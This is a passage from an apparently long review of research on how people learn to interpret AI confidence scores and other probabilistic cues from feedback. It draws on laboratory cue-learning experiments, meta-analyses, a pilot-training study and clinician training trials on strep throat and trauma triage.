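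This makes the delay results less encouraging. Late feedback seems to push people towards explicit rules, but when outcomes are noisy and there are many cues, those rules may be wrong. It also means that an employer can't find out how workers use a score just by asking them.

In another probabilistic task, people who learned to discount individual results tended to do better than those who kept adjusting to each one. Discounting makes sense once the general pattern is clear, as long as the relation between score and accuracy is stable. After an update to the AI, the same habit could make people slower to notice that this relation has changed.

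Errors in the verdicts are a separate problem, because they bias what people learn. Suppose outputs scored 90% really are right 90% of the time, but the person who checks them gets one verdict in ten wrong at random. The share that appears right is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A calibrated score now looks overconfident. At the low end, outputs scored 10% appear to be right 18% of the time. A moderator with thousands of checked decisions would still conclude that the scores were too extreme, and only a separate estimate of the checkers' error rate could correct that mistake.

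### Rare errors and unequal costs

Research on learning from experience often uses what economists call the clicking paradigm. *Feedback and efficient behavior* describes it as a task in which people choose repeatedly between two or more options without knowing the possible payoffs, and see a result after each choice. Someone who uses an AI tool without figures on its accuracy is in a similar position, repeatedly deciding whether to accept an output or check it.

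When errors are rare, most people who see only a small sample will underestimate how often they occur. Suppose outputs scored 99% are wrong one time in 100, and each of many workers learns the outcomes of 50 of them. About 61% of the workers will see no errors and may conclude that outputs with this score are never wrong. Another 31% will see one error, which suggests an error rate of 2%, and the remaining 9% or so will see more. The average impression is accurate, but most workers are too trusting and a few are far too suspicious. This partly explains Hogarth's observation that people who learn from experience do not overweight small risks.

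Differences in workers' early experience of an AI tool's errors can persist because they affect what workers do next. Workers who have seen no errors may stop checking, and if errors are found only by checking, they will continue to see none. Those who saw errors early may keep checking, and so see outcomes that could reassure them. Others may abandon the tool and learn nothing more about it. Li and Steyvers avoided these effects by making their AI wrong half the time and revealing every outcome.

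When stakes are high, one kind of mistake is usually worse than the other, and this changes what people can learn from outcomes. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, and the risk score is calibrated, the best policy is to test every patient who scores above 10%. Of the patients tested at a score of 20%, four out of five will turn out to be healthy, so most of those tests will look like mistakes even though the policy is correct.

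Maddox and Bohil ran an experiment with unequal costs and benefits. Performance stayed fairly flat when feedback was based on the true category, but improved when it was based on what the best possible decision-maker would have chosen. Delaying the feedback made no difference. For a hospital, this suggests that sending clinicians the outcomes of their decisions may not be enough to teach them a good cut-off, and that telling them what the best policy would have done could help more.

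None of these experiments made the decisions more serious, so it is unclear whether people learn faster or slower when a patient's health depends on the answer. Outcomes at work also reflect on the person who made the decision. A clinician who misses a tumour learns something about the AI, but may be too preoccupied with blame to treat the miss as one data point among many.

### From bars and dots to realistic material

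More realistic material can help or hinder learning, because people bring expectations to it, as Adelman found with cue names. Less obvious features of the material can also change the results. In Edmunds and colleagues' experiments, the effect of deferred feedback depended on whether the pictures showed dots or lines, so researchers can't assume the same effect with scans or bank transactions.

### Confidence scores without outcomes

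In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants looked at photographs of cities and chose one of three places. They then saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence score and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third, with 42 people in each.

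Participants received no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 26% recognised that the overconfident AI was overconfident, and 29% recognised that the underconfident one was underconfident. Participants chose between three descriptions (overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated), so random guesses would have been right a third of the time. Most thought the AI's confidence scores were appropriate.

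Participants nevertheless acted on the scores, adopting the advice of the underconfident AI 40% of the time, compared with 57% for the calibrated one and 70% for the overconfident one. The calibrated AI raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident AI by 7.2 and the underconfident AI by 6.5. A fairly modest error in the average score therefore reduced the benefit of using the AI by over a third.

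In a second experiment, another 126 people received feedback on each answer and a summary of the AI's performance. Li and colleagues also told them outright whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration, though surprisingly a quarter still got it wrong. Because participants had been told, this does not show that they learned it from outcomes.

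People would have needed a lot of feedback to work out for themselves whether their confidence matched their accuracy. By the calculation used for the workers in the previous section, it takes about 137 outcomes to tell an average confidence of 80% from a true accuracy of 70%, and about 181 to tell an average confidence of 60% from the same accuracy.

Knowing about the miscalibration did not significantly improve people's final accuracy. They rightly trusted the overconfident AI's scores less, but they also trusted its answers less, although those were as good as before. They could judge the photographs themselves, and they relied on their own judgment too often. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment had no useful judgment of their own, which may be one reason a corrected score helped them so much.

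Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, stated with high, moderate or slight confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was what Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated, and by 2 points when it was not.

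Fregosi and colleagues counted a single piece of advice as calibrated if it was right and highly confident, or wrong and only slightly confident. All participants saw calibrated and miscalibrated advice mixed together. These figures therefore compare individual pieces of advice whose confidence did or did not match their correctness, rather than a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. We would expect some difference between the two kinds of advice for anyone who paid attention to the confidence.

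Participants continued to be swayed by the AI's confidence, although it pointed the right way on eight of the 15 puzzles where it was high or low, hardly better than chance. They might eventually have learned to ignore it if they had seen the outcomes, but the published procedure has no step at which they learned the correct answers. An index of how often they rejected correct advice was 0.53 when the AI was highly confident and 5.96 when it was only slightly confident.

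### Learning from the score itself

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether an AI's scores could teach people something that outcomes had not. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images and saw the true answer after each. For another 100, they saw an AI's prediction instead, knowing that the AI was about 94% accurate. They then judged 180 images with no AI and no feedback.

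Each group of 100 saw a different version of the same AI. One version showed the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given how often it was right. Another showed recalibrated probabilities, which matched the AI's accuracy and so were close to 100% for most images. A third gave only the category. Calibration error in the table is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, so zero is perfect.

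| What the AI displayed | Display's own calibration error | Participants' error before the AI | Participants' error afterwards | Gain in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | About the same | 3.0 points |
| Category only | Not applicable | 0.067 | About the same | 2.6 points |

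Only the cautious display improved people's calibration. They were far too confident at first. When they gave a probability of 90%, the true frequency was about 65% on average, and after they saw the cautious AI it was about 77%. The accurate and confident display did not correct this overconfidence, because its certainty was justified by an ability the novices did not have.

People did not learn which cells were difficult, though. Their accuracy rose from about 70% by a similar amount in all three groups, and the cautious display produced no reliable extra gain in telling blasts from other cells. They seem to have become less certain in general. The experiment lasted under an hour for most people, so it's also unclear whether the change would last until the next day.

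The experiment measured people's confidence in their own judgments, not their understanding of the AI's score, but it suggests that workers who seldom learn outcomes may adopt the level of certainty they see on the screen. Whether this helps depends on how that certainty compares with their own ability. An AI that was overconfident, or merely much better than its users, could leave a novice as overconfident as before. The paper proposes keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labelling any version that developers have adjusted for teaching, rather than secretly making scores more cautious.

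## Meta-analyses comparing laboratory and field judgment

An experiment on delayed or missing feedback shows the effect of one working condition, but real jobs differ from the laboratory in many ways at once. Pooling studies from both settings gives some idea of the combined effect. In a 2007 working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 task environments from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006. Each environment was one task with its own cues, criterion and group of participants. They classed 208 as laboratory studies and 48 as field studies. For the version published in 2008, they used a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers and again found that task information was the most effective kind of feedback.

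### Similar achievement for different reasons

People judged almost as well in the field as in the laboratory. Mean achievement was 0.52 in the field and 0.56 in the laboratory, a difference that Karelaia and Hogarth call negligible. Two components of the lens model equation also differed. Matching, which is high when people weight the cues as the environment does, was lower in the field, at 0.74 against 0.83. Consistency was slightly higher in the field, at 0.84 against 0.80.

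The number of cues probably explains most of the gap in matching. Every field environment had more than three cues, compared with 24% of the laboratory ones. Matching averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more. When Karelaia and Hogarth looked only at environments with more than three cues, matching no longer differed significantly between the settings, and achievement was again about equal. This suggests that a clinician who must weigh an AI score alongside a dozen other signs will weight it less accurately than Li and Steyvers's participants, who had no other useful cue.

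The cues in field studies also overlapped more. Two cues are redundant when they tend to agree, as an AI score and a radiologist's impression of a scan often will. Every field environment had some redundancy, but 62% of the laboratory environments had none. Where redundancy was high, achievement was 0.61 in the field and 0.36 in the laboratory, but the laboratory figure comes from just seven environments. Karelaia and Hogarth's test implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 0.05 to 0.45, so the true gap could be very small or very large.

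In the field studies, people were also more consistent when the environment was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52), but the laboratory studies showed no relation. A good AI score makes the environment more predictable, so it might make people's judgments at work steadier, and laboratory experiments would not detect that benefit. This is only a possibility, because the correlation is based on 45 environments that differed in many other ways.

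### How much people learned

In 186 of the environments, participants practised over several blocks of trials. Karelaia and Hogarth could compare the first and last blocks in most of these, and found that achievement had risen from 0.41 to 0.59 after an average of 103 trials.

To separate people's skill from the difficulty of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth multiplied matching by consistency and left out predictability. On this measure, people who had practised scored 0.81 in the field and 0.70 in the laboratory, while those who had not scored 0.52 and 0.55. The result surprised Karelaia and Hogarth, who had expected cue relations to be easier to learn in the laboratory. They suggest that redundancy helped. When cues were highly redundant, performance was 0.46 without practice and 0.83 with it, but when cues were independent, performance was about the same with or without practice.

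The 0.81 and 0.70 are final levels, and the field participants may have started higher, so the difference is not evidence that people learn faster at work. When Karelaia and Hogarth analysed the improvement itself, allowing for starting level and features of the task, they found no significant difference between laboratory and field. The field participants also had repeated blocks of trials, which most clinicians and analysts do not get.

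The pooled data show little about how quickly people learn. In one of three regressions, achievement was about 0.06 higher for every extra 100 trials. The other two showed no significant effect of the number of trials.

### Outcome feedback and task information

The simple averages for each kind of feedback are misleading. The table uses the same measure of performance, matching multiplied by consistency. Some environments offered more than one kind of feedback, so they count in more than one row.

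| Feedback | Environments | Performance at the start | Gain | Performance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Outcome feedback | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Other | 4 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

People who received no feedback appear to have gained more than people who saw every outcome. People with task information gained the most, but they started lowest and finished at the same level as the group that saw every outcome. Different experimenters chose different tasks for each kind of feedback, so the rows are not directly comparable.

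Karelaia and Hogarth used regressions that adjusted for starting performance, the number and redundancy of cues, the number of trials, the participants' expertise and several other features. They found no evidence that outcome feedback or cognitive feedback improved performance. Task information added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the gain, a significant effect in all three versions of the analysis.

The evidence that task information helps is weaker for achievement itself, where none of the regressions showed a significant effect. This may be compatible with the benefit for performance. In an environment with a predictability of 0.80, an extra 0.08 to 0.12 in performance would raise achievement by only about 0.06 to 0.10, and an effect that small could easily go undetected in an analysis of 98 environments.

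People may still be able to learn from outcomes despite the result for outcome feedback. Most of the learning environments provided such feedback, so there were few without it for comparison. Earlier research that Karelaia and Hogarth cite found that outcomes help in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones, where they may even hinder learning. Li and Steyvers's task was about as simple as possible, and the participants who worked out the reversed score could only have done so from outcomes. The pooled result is a reason to expect less learning from outcomes when the score is one of many cues.

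*The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a meta-analysis of 607 effects from research on feedback in general, found that feedback improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. The paper proposes that feedback shifts people's attention between learning the task, their motivation and themselves. If so, a hospital that sends clinicians a list of their errors might get them thinking about their reputations instead of the score.

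### A table of accuracy by score band

Karelaia and Hogarth's findings favour giving users a table of accuracy by score band, because such a table is task information. For system C, the overconfident system from the first section, the table would need only two lines, showing that outputs scored 99% are correct 90% of the time and outputs scored 80% are correct 50% of the time. Workers would have this information on their first day, without each having to collect dozens of verified cases.

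The employer would still have to collect them. With 200 randomly chosen and correctly verified cases in each band, the estimate would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points for the upper band and 7 for the lower. The employer would need a new sample whenever the supplier changed the model. A table based on appeals or returning patients would have the same bias as those cases.

The meta-analysis gives only indirect support because achievement is a correlation and does not measure calibration. Of two workers who use only system C's score, one might believe the displayed 99% and 80% while the other knows that the true figures are 90% and 50%. Both have an achievement of 0.44 because they rank the outputs in the same way, but only the second knows that half of the outputs scored 80% are wrong. Karelaia and Hogarth's result therefore concerns how well people weight several cues, whereas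 the table is mainly meant to correct what people think a single cue means.

The worker also has to combine the table with other evidence. Li and colleagues' participants did not become significantly more accurate after being told that an AI was overconfident or underconfident, partly because they relied too much on their own judgment. They received only a description of the bias, and a table would be more specific. In some studies that Karelaia and Hogarth cite, task information worked better when combined with outcome or cognitive feedback, but in others it was sufficient alone. A preliminary analysis of their own data suggested that task information helps more when cues are redundant. That would be encouraging for AI scores, which often overlap with what the worker can see, but Karelaia and Hogarth had too few environments to test it properly.

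### Missing jobs and hidden individuals

The similarity between laboratory and field applies only to jobs where researchers could establish the correct answer. Karelaia and Hogarth began with about 200 works and excluded any without data on the criterion, because achievement cannot be calculated without those data. This removed some of the jobs where learning is likely to be hardest. A study of moderators who never find out whether their decisions were correct could have qualified only if the researchers had an independent standard of correctness. The included field studies therefore cannot show how people learn when outcomes are missing.

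Even among the included studies, "field" covers several differences from the laboratory. Coppock and Green (2015) point out that laboratory and field studies typically differ in their participants, context, treatments and outcome measures. The effects of these differences could cancel out. For example, real material might help people while the larger number of cues hinders them, leaving the laboratory and field averages much the same.

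The data points are also group averages, with a mean of 19 people per environment. An average can't show whether everyone learned a little or, as with Li and Steyvers's reversed score, some people learned a lot and others almost nothing. An employer who plans supervision around the average would stop supervising some workers too early.

The significance tests should also be read with some caution because they assume the environments are random draws from a larger population, which Karelaia and Hogarth themselves call "patently a false assumption". Researchers picked tasks that were convenient or theoretically interesting, and many papers contributed several environments.

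### Differences between occupations

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, excluded every study in which participants received continuing feedback or could learn during the task, reasoning that managers and physicians seldom have that opportunity in daily work. This left 31 studies with 49 tasks and 1,055 participants. Average achievement was 0.39, close to the 0.44 in Karelaia and Hogarth's environments without practice, although the two meta-analyses share some studies.

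They also corrected for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If people give different answers to the same case on different days, or if the criterion is itself an unreliable measurement, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judgments × reliability of the criterion)

Where medical studies did not report how reliable the judgments were, Kaufmann and colleagues used an average reliability of 0.73 from other research. If the criterion is a second physician's opinion and both physicians' judgments have that reliability, a true correlation of 0.55 will appear as 0.40. The table shows average achievement before and after their corrections.

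| Field | Tasks | Achievement | Achievement after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 14 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Education | 4 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Medicine | 10 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Miscellaneous | 12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Business | 9 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| All | 49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Correcting for an unreliable criterion makes sense, because a judge should not be penalized for errors in the criterion. Correcting for unreliable judgments is harder to justify if the aim is to predict results at work. A radiologist who reads the same scan differently on Monday and Friday will make more mistakes, and the uncorrected judgments are the ones that affect patients.

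Accuracy also varies widely within each field, which the averages don't show. Three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from biopsy slides, and their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived. Nuclear medicine physicians estimating the probability of coronary artery disease reached a correlation of 0.47. The average for medicine is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on any particular medical task. In the miscellaneous group, two expert and two student weather forecasters reached 0.96 for temperature and just over 0.7 for rain and snow.

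The ranking of the fields is also uncertain. Business ranked first largely because of three studies of students, whose achievement averaged 0.63, compared with 0.36 for business experts. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for studies that might have gone unpublished, the figure for business dropped from 0.55 to 0.22. Even without that correction, their results imply that achievement would fall between 0.27 and 0.63 in about four-fifths of comparable tasks.

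Using students as participants may matter less than the choice of task. Across fields, Kaufmann and colleagues found an achievement of 0.37 for experts and 0.40 for students. Only the weather study compared the two groups on the same tasks, so experts in the other studies may have had harder ones. Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for some differences between tasks and found that experts applied their rules more consistently than novices but weighted the cues no better. In some of their regressions, experts also improved less with practice. An experienced radiologist might therefore be slower than a student to adjust how much weight to give an unfamiliar score.

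### How well laboratory effects match field effects

Achievement could be similar in both settings even if a change such as adding feedback worked in only one of them. Other meta-analyses compare effects in the laboratory with effects in the field. *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman, 1999) drew 38 such comparisons from 21 meta-analyses, on topics including aggression, leadership and memory, and found that laboratory and field effects corresponded closely. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) repeated the analysis with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses.

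The overall correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.71 after Mitchell removed one outlier, close to the 0.73 in the earlier study. It varied widely between subfields, at 0.89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and 0.53 in social psychology. Laboratory research on performance evaluation, one of the workplace topics closest to judgment, predicted field results less well than other workplace research. In human experimental psychology, probably the category nearest to cue learning, the correlation was 0.61, but Mitchell had only five comparisons, so the confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.97.

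Mitchell's results support the view that the direction of a laboratory effect transfers to the field better than its size. Of 215 laboratory effects, 30 (14%) had the opposite sign in the field. This happened to 23% of small effects but fewer than 3% of large ones. The improvement in Li and Steyvers's experiment was large, so its direction is probably more likely than most to hold in the field. This inference applies only where workers receive outcomes, because Mitchell compared laboratory and field versions of the same effect and did not test what happens when its cause is missing.

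Laboratory effects predict the size of field effects much less well than the correlation of 0.71 between them might suggest. The correlation would be just as high if every field effect were half as large as its laboratory counterpart. Mitchell found no such shrinkage on average, as the mean effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.17 in both settings. But the differences between paired effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, so in a typical pair the laboratory result could differ from the field result by as much as the average effect.

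High stakes may be one reason for such differences. *Unjustified generalization* gives an example from research on stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019) found that the effect was smaller in studies that more closely resembled real high-stakes testing. Learning to use a confidence score is a very different process, so its effects need not shrink in the same way, but the example shows why an employer should not assume that an improvement measured with one-cent rewards will be as large when a patient's diagnosis is at stake.

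## Training and follow-up studies of clinicians and pilots

In *External validity of individual differences in multiple cue probability learning*, Matton, Raufaste and Vautier (2013) studied applicants to ENAC, a French school for airline pilots. The applicants took a cue-learning task during their entrance tests. The school did not use the results to choose trainees, but nobody told the applicants this, so they had good reason to think the task counted. The researchers then followed the successful applicants through two and a half to three years of training. They knew of no earlier study that had related performance on such a task to performance in highly skilled training.

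### From the entrance test to the cockpit

On each of 60 trials, applicants saw two or three vertical bars (the cues) on a screen, predicted the height of another bar, and then saw its true height. The true height rose with one cue and fell with another, and the third cue was almost irrelevant. There was little random error, so someone who weighted the cues perfectly would have reached an achievement of about 0.96. The first five trials were for practice. Applicants had 10 minutes in 2006 and 15 in later years.

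| Year | Cues | Applicants | Achievement, first 20 scored trials | Achievement, last 20 trials | Applicants who entered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | One rising, one falling | 556 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 44 |
| 2007 | The same, plus one irrelevant | 701 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 60 |
| 2010 | As in 2007 | 412 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 28 |

Most applicants learned the relation, but in every year a few were still predicting in the wrong direction at the end. In an earlier study of a similar two-cue task, all 98 young adults learned the relation, but they had 150 trials and no time limit. Matton and colleagues suggest that the stress of a selection test may have overloaded some applicants. The shorter, timed task could also explain the difference, so we can't tell from this comparison whether high stakes slow learning.

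Of the 132 trainees, 40 had difficulties, meaning they needed extra flying hours or failed the course. Matton and colleagues divided the trainees into quarters by their final achievement on the task. In the lowest quarter, 45% had difficulties, compared with 27%, 24% and 24% in the others. With the trainees split at an achievement of 0.50, 16 of the 36 poor learners (44%) had difficulties, compared with 24 of the 96 better learners (25%).

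That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the evidence is weaker than the p-value alone would indicate. Matton and colleagues chose the 0.50 cut-off after seeing the pattern in the data. When they used the achievement scores instead of groups, the association was no longer significant (p = 0.19). With so few trainees, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 38 percentage points. A correlation over 20 trials is also a rough measure of one person's learning, so someone whose true achievement was 0.60 could easily score from 0.2 to 0.8.

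Pooling the three years could also create a false link between poor cue learning and trouble in training. The 2006 task was easier, so trainees of equal ability were more likely to fall below 0.50 in 2007 and 2010. If those two classes also had more trouble in training for an unrelated reason, such as stricter examiners, poor learners would appear to struggle more in the pooled data. The published regressions adjust for cognitive test scores but not for year of entry.

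Selection also limits how widely the result applies. Only about 8% of the applicants who took the task entered training, after passing written exams, cognitive tests and interviews. The school had not selected on cue learning, and the trainees' final scores varied nearly as much as those of all applicants, so the sample still included many poor cue learners. But all the trainees had passed the school's demanding tests, and the result might differ for people who have not passed similar ones, including most people who work with AI systems.

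Even if the association is real, it is about which people struggle, not how fast anyone learns. If every trainee needed 40 times as many examples in an aircraft as on the screen, the slowest learners in the laboratory would still be the slowest in the cockpit. The test would predict difficulties just as well, but a forecast based on the laboratory learning curve would be wrong by a factor of 40. Matton and colleagues recorded one result per trainee after years of instruction, so they had no cockpit learning curve to compare with the laboratory one. Trainees also get explanations from flight instructors, which they did not get from the bars on the screen.

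The two results could also share a cause other than learning from outcomes. Poor learners may have trouble thinking clearly under pressure, which would hurt them both in an entrance test and in an aircraft. General cognitive ability is a less likely explanation, because it correlated only 0.16 with final achievement among the applicants. The odds of difficulty were also about 2.4 times as high for poor learners in both the upper and lower halves of the cognitive scores.

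A task like this would probably be a poor way to decide who should work with an AI confidence score. More than half of the poor learners had no difficulties in training, and most of the trainees who did have difficulties were in the better group. The task also included a cue that fell as the outcome rose, whereas an ordinary confidence score rises with accuracy. In research that Matton and colleagues cite, people with greater working memory capacity did better when some cues rose and others fell, but had no advantage when all the cues rose. Some of the people who did badly on ENAC's task might therefore use a confidence score well.

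### Training doctors to estimate the chance of strep throat

A more direct test of transfer is to teach professionals how well each cue predicts the outcome and then observe their judgments on real cases. Roy Poses, Robert Wigton and colleagues did this with doctors diagnosing sore throats. Doctors prescribe antibiotics for sore throats caused by streptococcal bacteria, but most sore throats have other causes. A laboratory culture of a throat swab shows whether the bacteria are present. While they wait for the result, doctors have to judge from signs such as fever, swollen glands and the look of the tonsils.

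The programme's grant record from the US National Institutes of Health, NIH (1985), describes the training. Doctors estimated the probability of disease in simulated patients, and after each case a computer compared their estimate with that of a validated statistical model. At the end of a series, a graph compared the weight the doctors had given each sign with its weight in the model. Doctors also attended a lecture and received continuing information about real patients. To measure the effect, the researchers planned to collect doctors' probability estimates for real patients before and after the training, and to compare the change with that in an untrained group. Doctors would give each estimate before the patient's test results came back.

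This was far more help than participants in the standard laboratory task receive. It combined task information, cognitive feedback and some information about outcomes, so if it succeeded, researchers could not tell which of them had worked.

In *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (1990), 11 experienced student-health doctors had a one-hour lecture, three computer sessions and monthly reports on what percentage of cultures were positive. Their predictions for simulated patients improved. In *Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, Poses (1992) tested a similar combination with 14 experienced doctors and called it promising. Both groups were small, but experienced doctors evidently still had something to learn about common signs of a common illness.

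Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995, *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*) went back to data from a controlled trial at two university health services. Doctors in Pennsylvania had received the training and doctors in Nebraska a standard lecture. The trained doctors overestimated the probability of strep much less than before but, more importantly, did not prescribe fewer antibiotics. They prescribed them to 100 of 290 patients (34.5%) before the training and 90 of 225 (40%) afterwards. Differences between individual doctors did not shrink, and the signs associated with a prescription stayed much the same. In Nebraska, neither estimates nor treatment changed much.

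If the patients were independent of one another, the change in prescribing could plausibly be anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 14. A modest reduction is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely. The analysis was not planned as part of the original trial, and each condition had only one site, so something local to Pennsylvania could have kept prescribing high.

### From a probability to a treatment

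It can be sensible for a doctor to make the same treatment decision even after their estimate improves, because the probability at which they should treat depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If failing to treat an ill patient is four times as bad as treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat when the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A doctor who lowers a patient's estimated chance of strep from 60% to 30% should therefore still prescribe.

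This does not explain the Pennsylvania result very well. About two-thirds of patients went without antibiotics before the training, so if the doctors were using a cut-off, many patients were already below it. When the estimates fell markedly, some patients just above the cut-off should have dropped below it. Either the doctors lowered their cut-off along with their estimates, or their prescriptions had never depended on the probabilities they wrote down. They may have prescribed as soon as they saw inflamed tonsils, or responded to what patients wanted, and estimated a probability only because the researchers asked for one.

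In *Does clinical error contribute to unnecessary antibiotic use?*, McIsaac and Butler studied 517 patients with sore throats and found that unnecessary prescribing rose steeply with family doctors' overestimates of the probability of strep. When estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true probability, 5.1% of patients received an unnecessary antibiotic, compared with 78.3% when doctors overestimated by 50 points or more. This correlation cannot show what happens when somebody corrects the estimate, though without the trial people would probably have expected better estimates to change prescribing. A patient who looks very ill may prompt both a high estimate and a prescription, and a doctor who has already decided to prescribe may give a higher estimate to match.

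Reminding doctors to use a score did not help either. In *Effect on Antibiotic Prescribing of Repeated Clinical Prompts* (McIsaac, Goel and colleagues, 2002), notes in patients' charts repeatedly prompted family doctors to use a sore-throat score, but unnecessary prescribing did not fall. The trial had several problems in how it was run, and its full title describes it as a failed study, so it is weak evidence against scores.

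The seriousness of a disease seems to affect how people act on a given probability. In *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, an online study, general practitioners made decisions about possible appendicitis and possible strep throat. When they thought the probability of disease was low, they still investigated or treated in 124 of 318 appendicitis cases (39%), compared with 14 of 200 sore throat cases (7%). One would expect this difference because missing appendicitis is much more dangerous, but the comparison assumes that "low" covered similar probabilities for both diseases. A clinician interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* also described often treating patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia".

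A worker who has learned that an AI's "80%" means 50% may still make the same decisions as before. In some jobs that will be right, because both figures are well above or well below the cut-off at which the decision should change. In others, the decision should have changed, and the learning was useless. An employer has to look at workers' decisions as well as their estimates to tell the difference, and should set the cut-off before training anyone to read the score.

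Training aimed at the decision itself has done better. In *Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines*, Mohan, Chang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 800 US emergency doctors to play a video game about injured patients or to receive their usual education. Doctors played for two hours at first, then for 20 minutes each quarter. The game was meant to let them learn from their decisions without affecting real patients, according to University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Video Game Improves Emergency Doctor Trauma Triage Decision Making*.

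Over the following year, doctors who had played the game failed to transfer 49% of severely injured older patients to a trauma centre, compared with 57% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 7 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 13). The doctors who had played the game did not transfer more patients with minor injuries, so they had not just started transferring every patient.

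The doctors could hardly have learned this from real work, because they saw so few severe injuries. The 800 doctors treated 41,073 injured patients whom the researchers could trace through insurance claims, but only 1,738 of these patients had severe injuries, or about two per doctor that year. A simulation can supply rare cases quickly, which would be just as useful for showing staff the confident mistakes of an accurate AI system. The trial compared the game only with ordinary education, so it is unclear whether the doctors learned cues better or just became more willing to transfer patients when in doubt. The rate of death or readmission within 30 days was about the same in both groups, although the confidence interval ranged from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 4.

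### Years of throat cultures and chest X-rays

Throat cultures also provide a rare record of what doctors learn from ordinary feedback, in conditions closer to the laboratory's than most workplaces offer. *A Five-Year Experience With Throat Cultures* (Shank and Powell, 1984) reports on 3,982 cultures collected at a training practice for family doctors in Iowa between 1978 and 1983. Doctors had to classify each sore throat as streptococcal or not before they saw the result. Every patient with a sore throat had a culture, whatever the doctor thought, so the feedback was not selective. Results also came quickly enough for the practice to telephone untreated patients with positive cultures the following day.

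The doctors were wrong in 12% of the cases they called non-streptococcal and 69% of those they called streptococcal. Shank and Powell found no consistent improvement over the five years among either the residents or the faculty who taught them, even though the doctors received regular feedback.

Each resident may have had too few cases to learn how to combine several signs. The residents came in eight groups of eight or nine and took 3,303 cultures in total, or about 50 each over up to three years or so. Perhaps eight of each resident's cultures were positive. But a typical resident would have diagnosed strep about 12 times, and about eight of those diagnoses would have been wrong, which ought to be noticeable. Perhaps the residents did notice but thought it safer to suspect strep too often than to miss it. They had to choose one of two labels, so their answers may have reflected caution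 as well as belief.

The error rates are also a poor measure of skill. Between the first and last years, the share of the faculty's "non-streptococcal" patients who had positive cultures fell from 17% to 3%, while the faculty's error rate for "streptococcal" patients rose from 45% to 62%. Three of the six resident groups for which Shank and Powell give yearly figures showed the same pattern. Doctors who had become quicker to suspect strep would produce this pattern, but so would a decline in infections, even if the doctors' judgment had stayed the same. Either change could hide some real learning or some deterioration.

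When faculty diagnosed strep, they were wrong 58% of the time, compared with 70% for residents. This difference is similarly ambiguous. Shank and Powell suggest that the faculty's skill had taken more than five years to develop. However, the faculty also missed slightly more infections, 16% compared with 12%. The difference in missed infections could be due to chance, but one would expect both differences if the faculty were simply more reluctant to diagnose strep.

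Berwick and Thibodeau (1983) tested whether doctors with more training made better predictions, using probability estimates from 56 paediatricians at different stages of training for 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. For X-rays, the more highly trained doctors were better calibrated and better at distinguishing patients with pneumonia from those without. For throat cultures, neither calibration nor discrimination improved consistently with training.

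The same doctors made both kinds of prediction, and the tests were positive about equally often (29% of X-rays and 33% of cultures), so a general inability to learn probabilities cannot explain the difference. The likeliest explanation is that the signs of strep are poor cues. Shank and Powell cite research in which swollen glands were the sign most regularly associated with a positive culture, yet only 49% of patients with swollen glands had the bacteria. The culture is also an imperfect guide to illness, because some people carry the bacteria harmlessly. The throat-culture results fit Kahneman and Klein's view that people struggle with weak cues.

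Berwick and Thibodeau compared doctors at different levels of seniority instead of following the same doctors over time, so the more senior doctors may have differed in other ways. Such differences would be unlikely to affect only one of the two tests, though. The study also had only about seven X-rays and 11 cultures per doctor, too few to describe how any individual learned.

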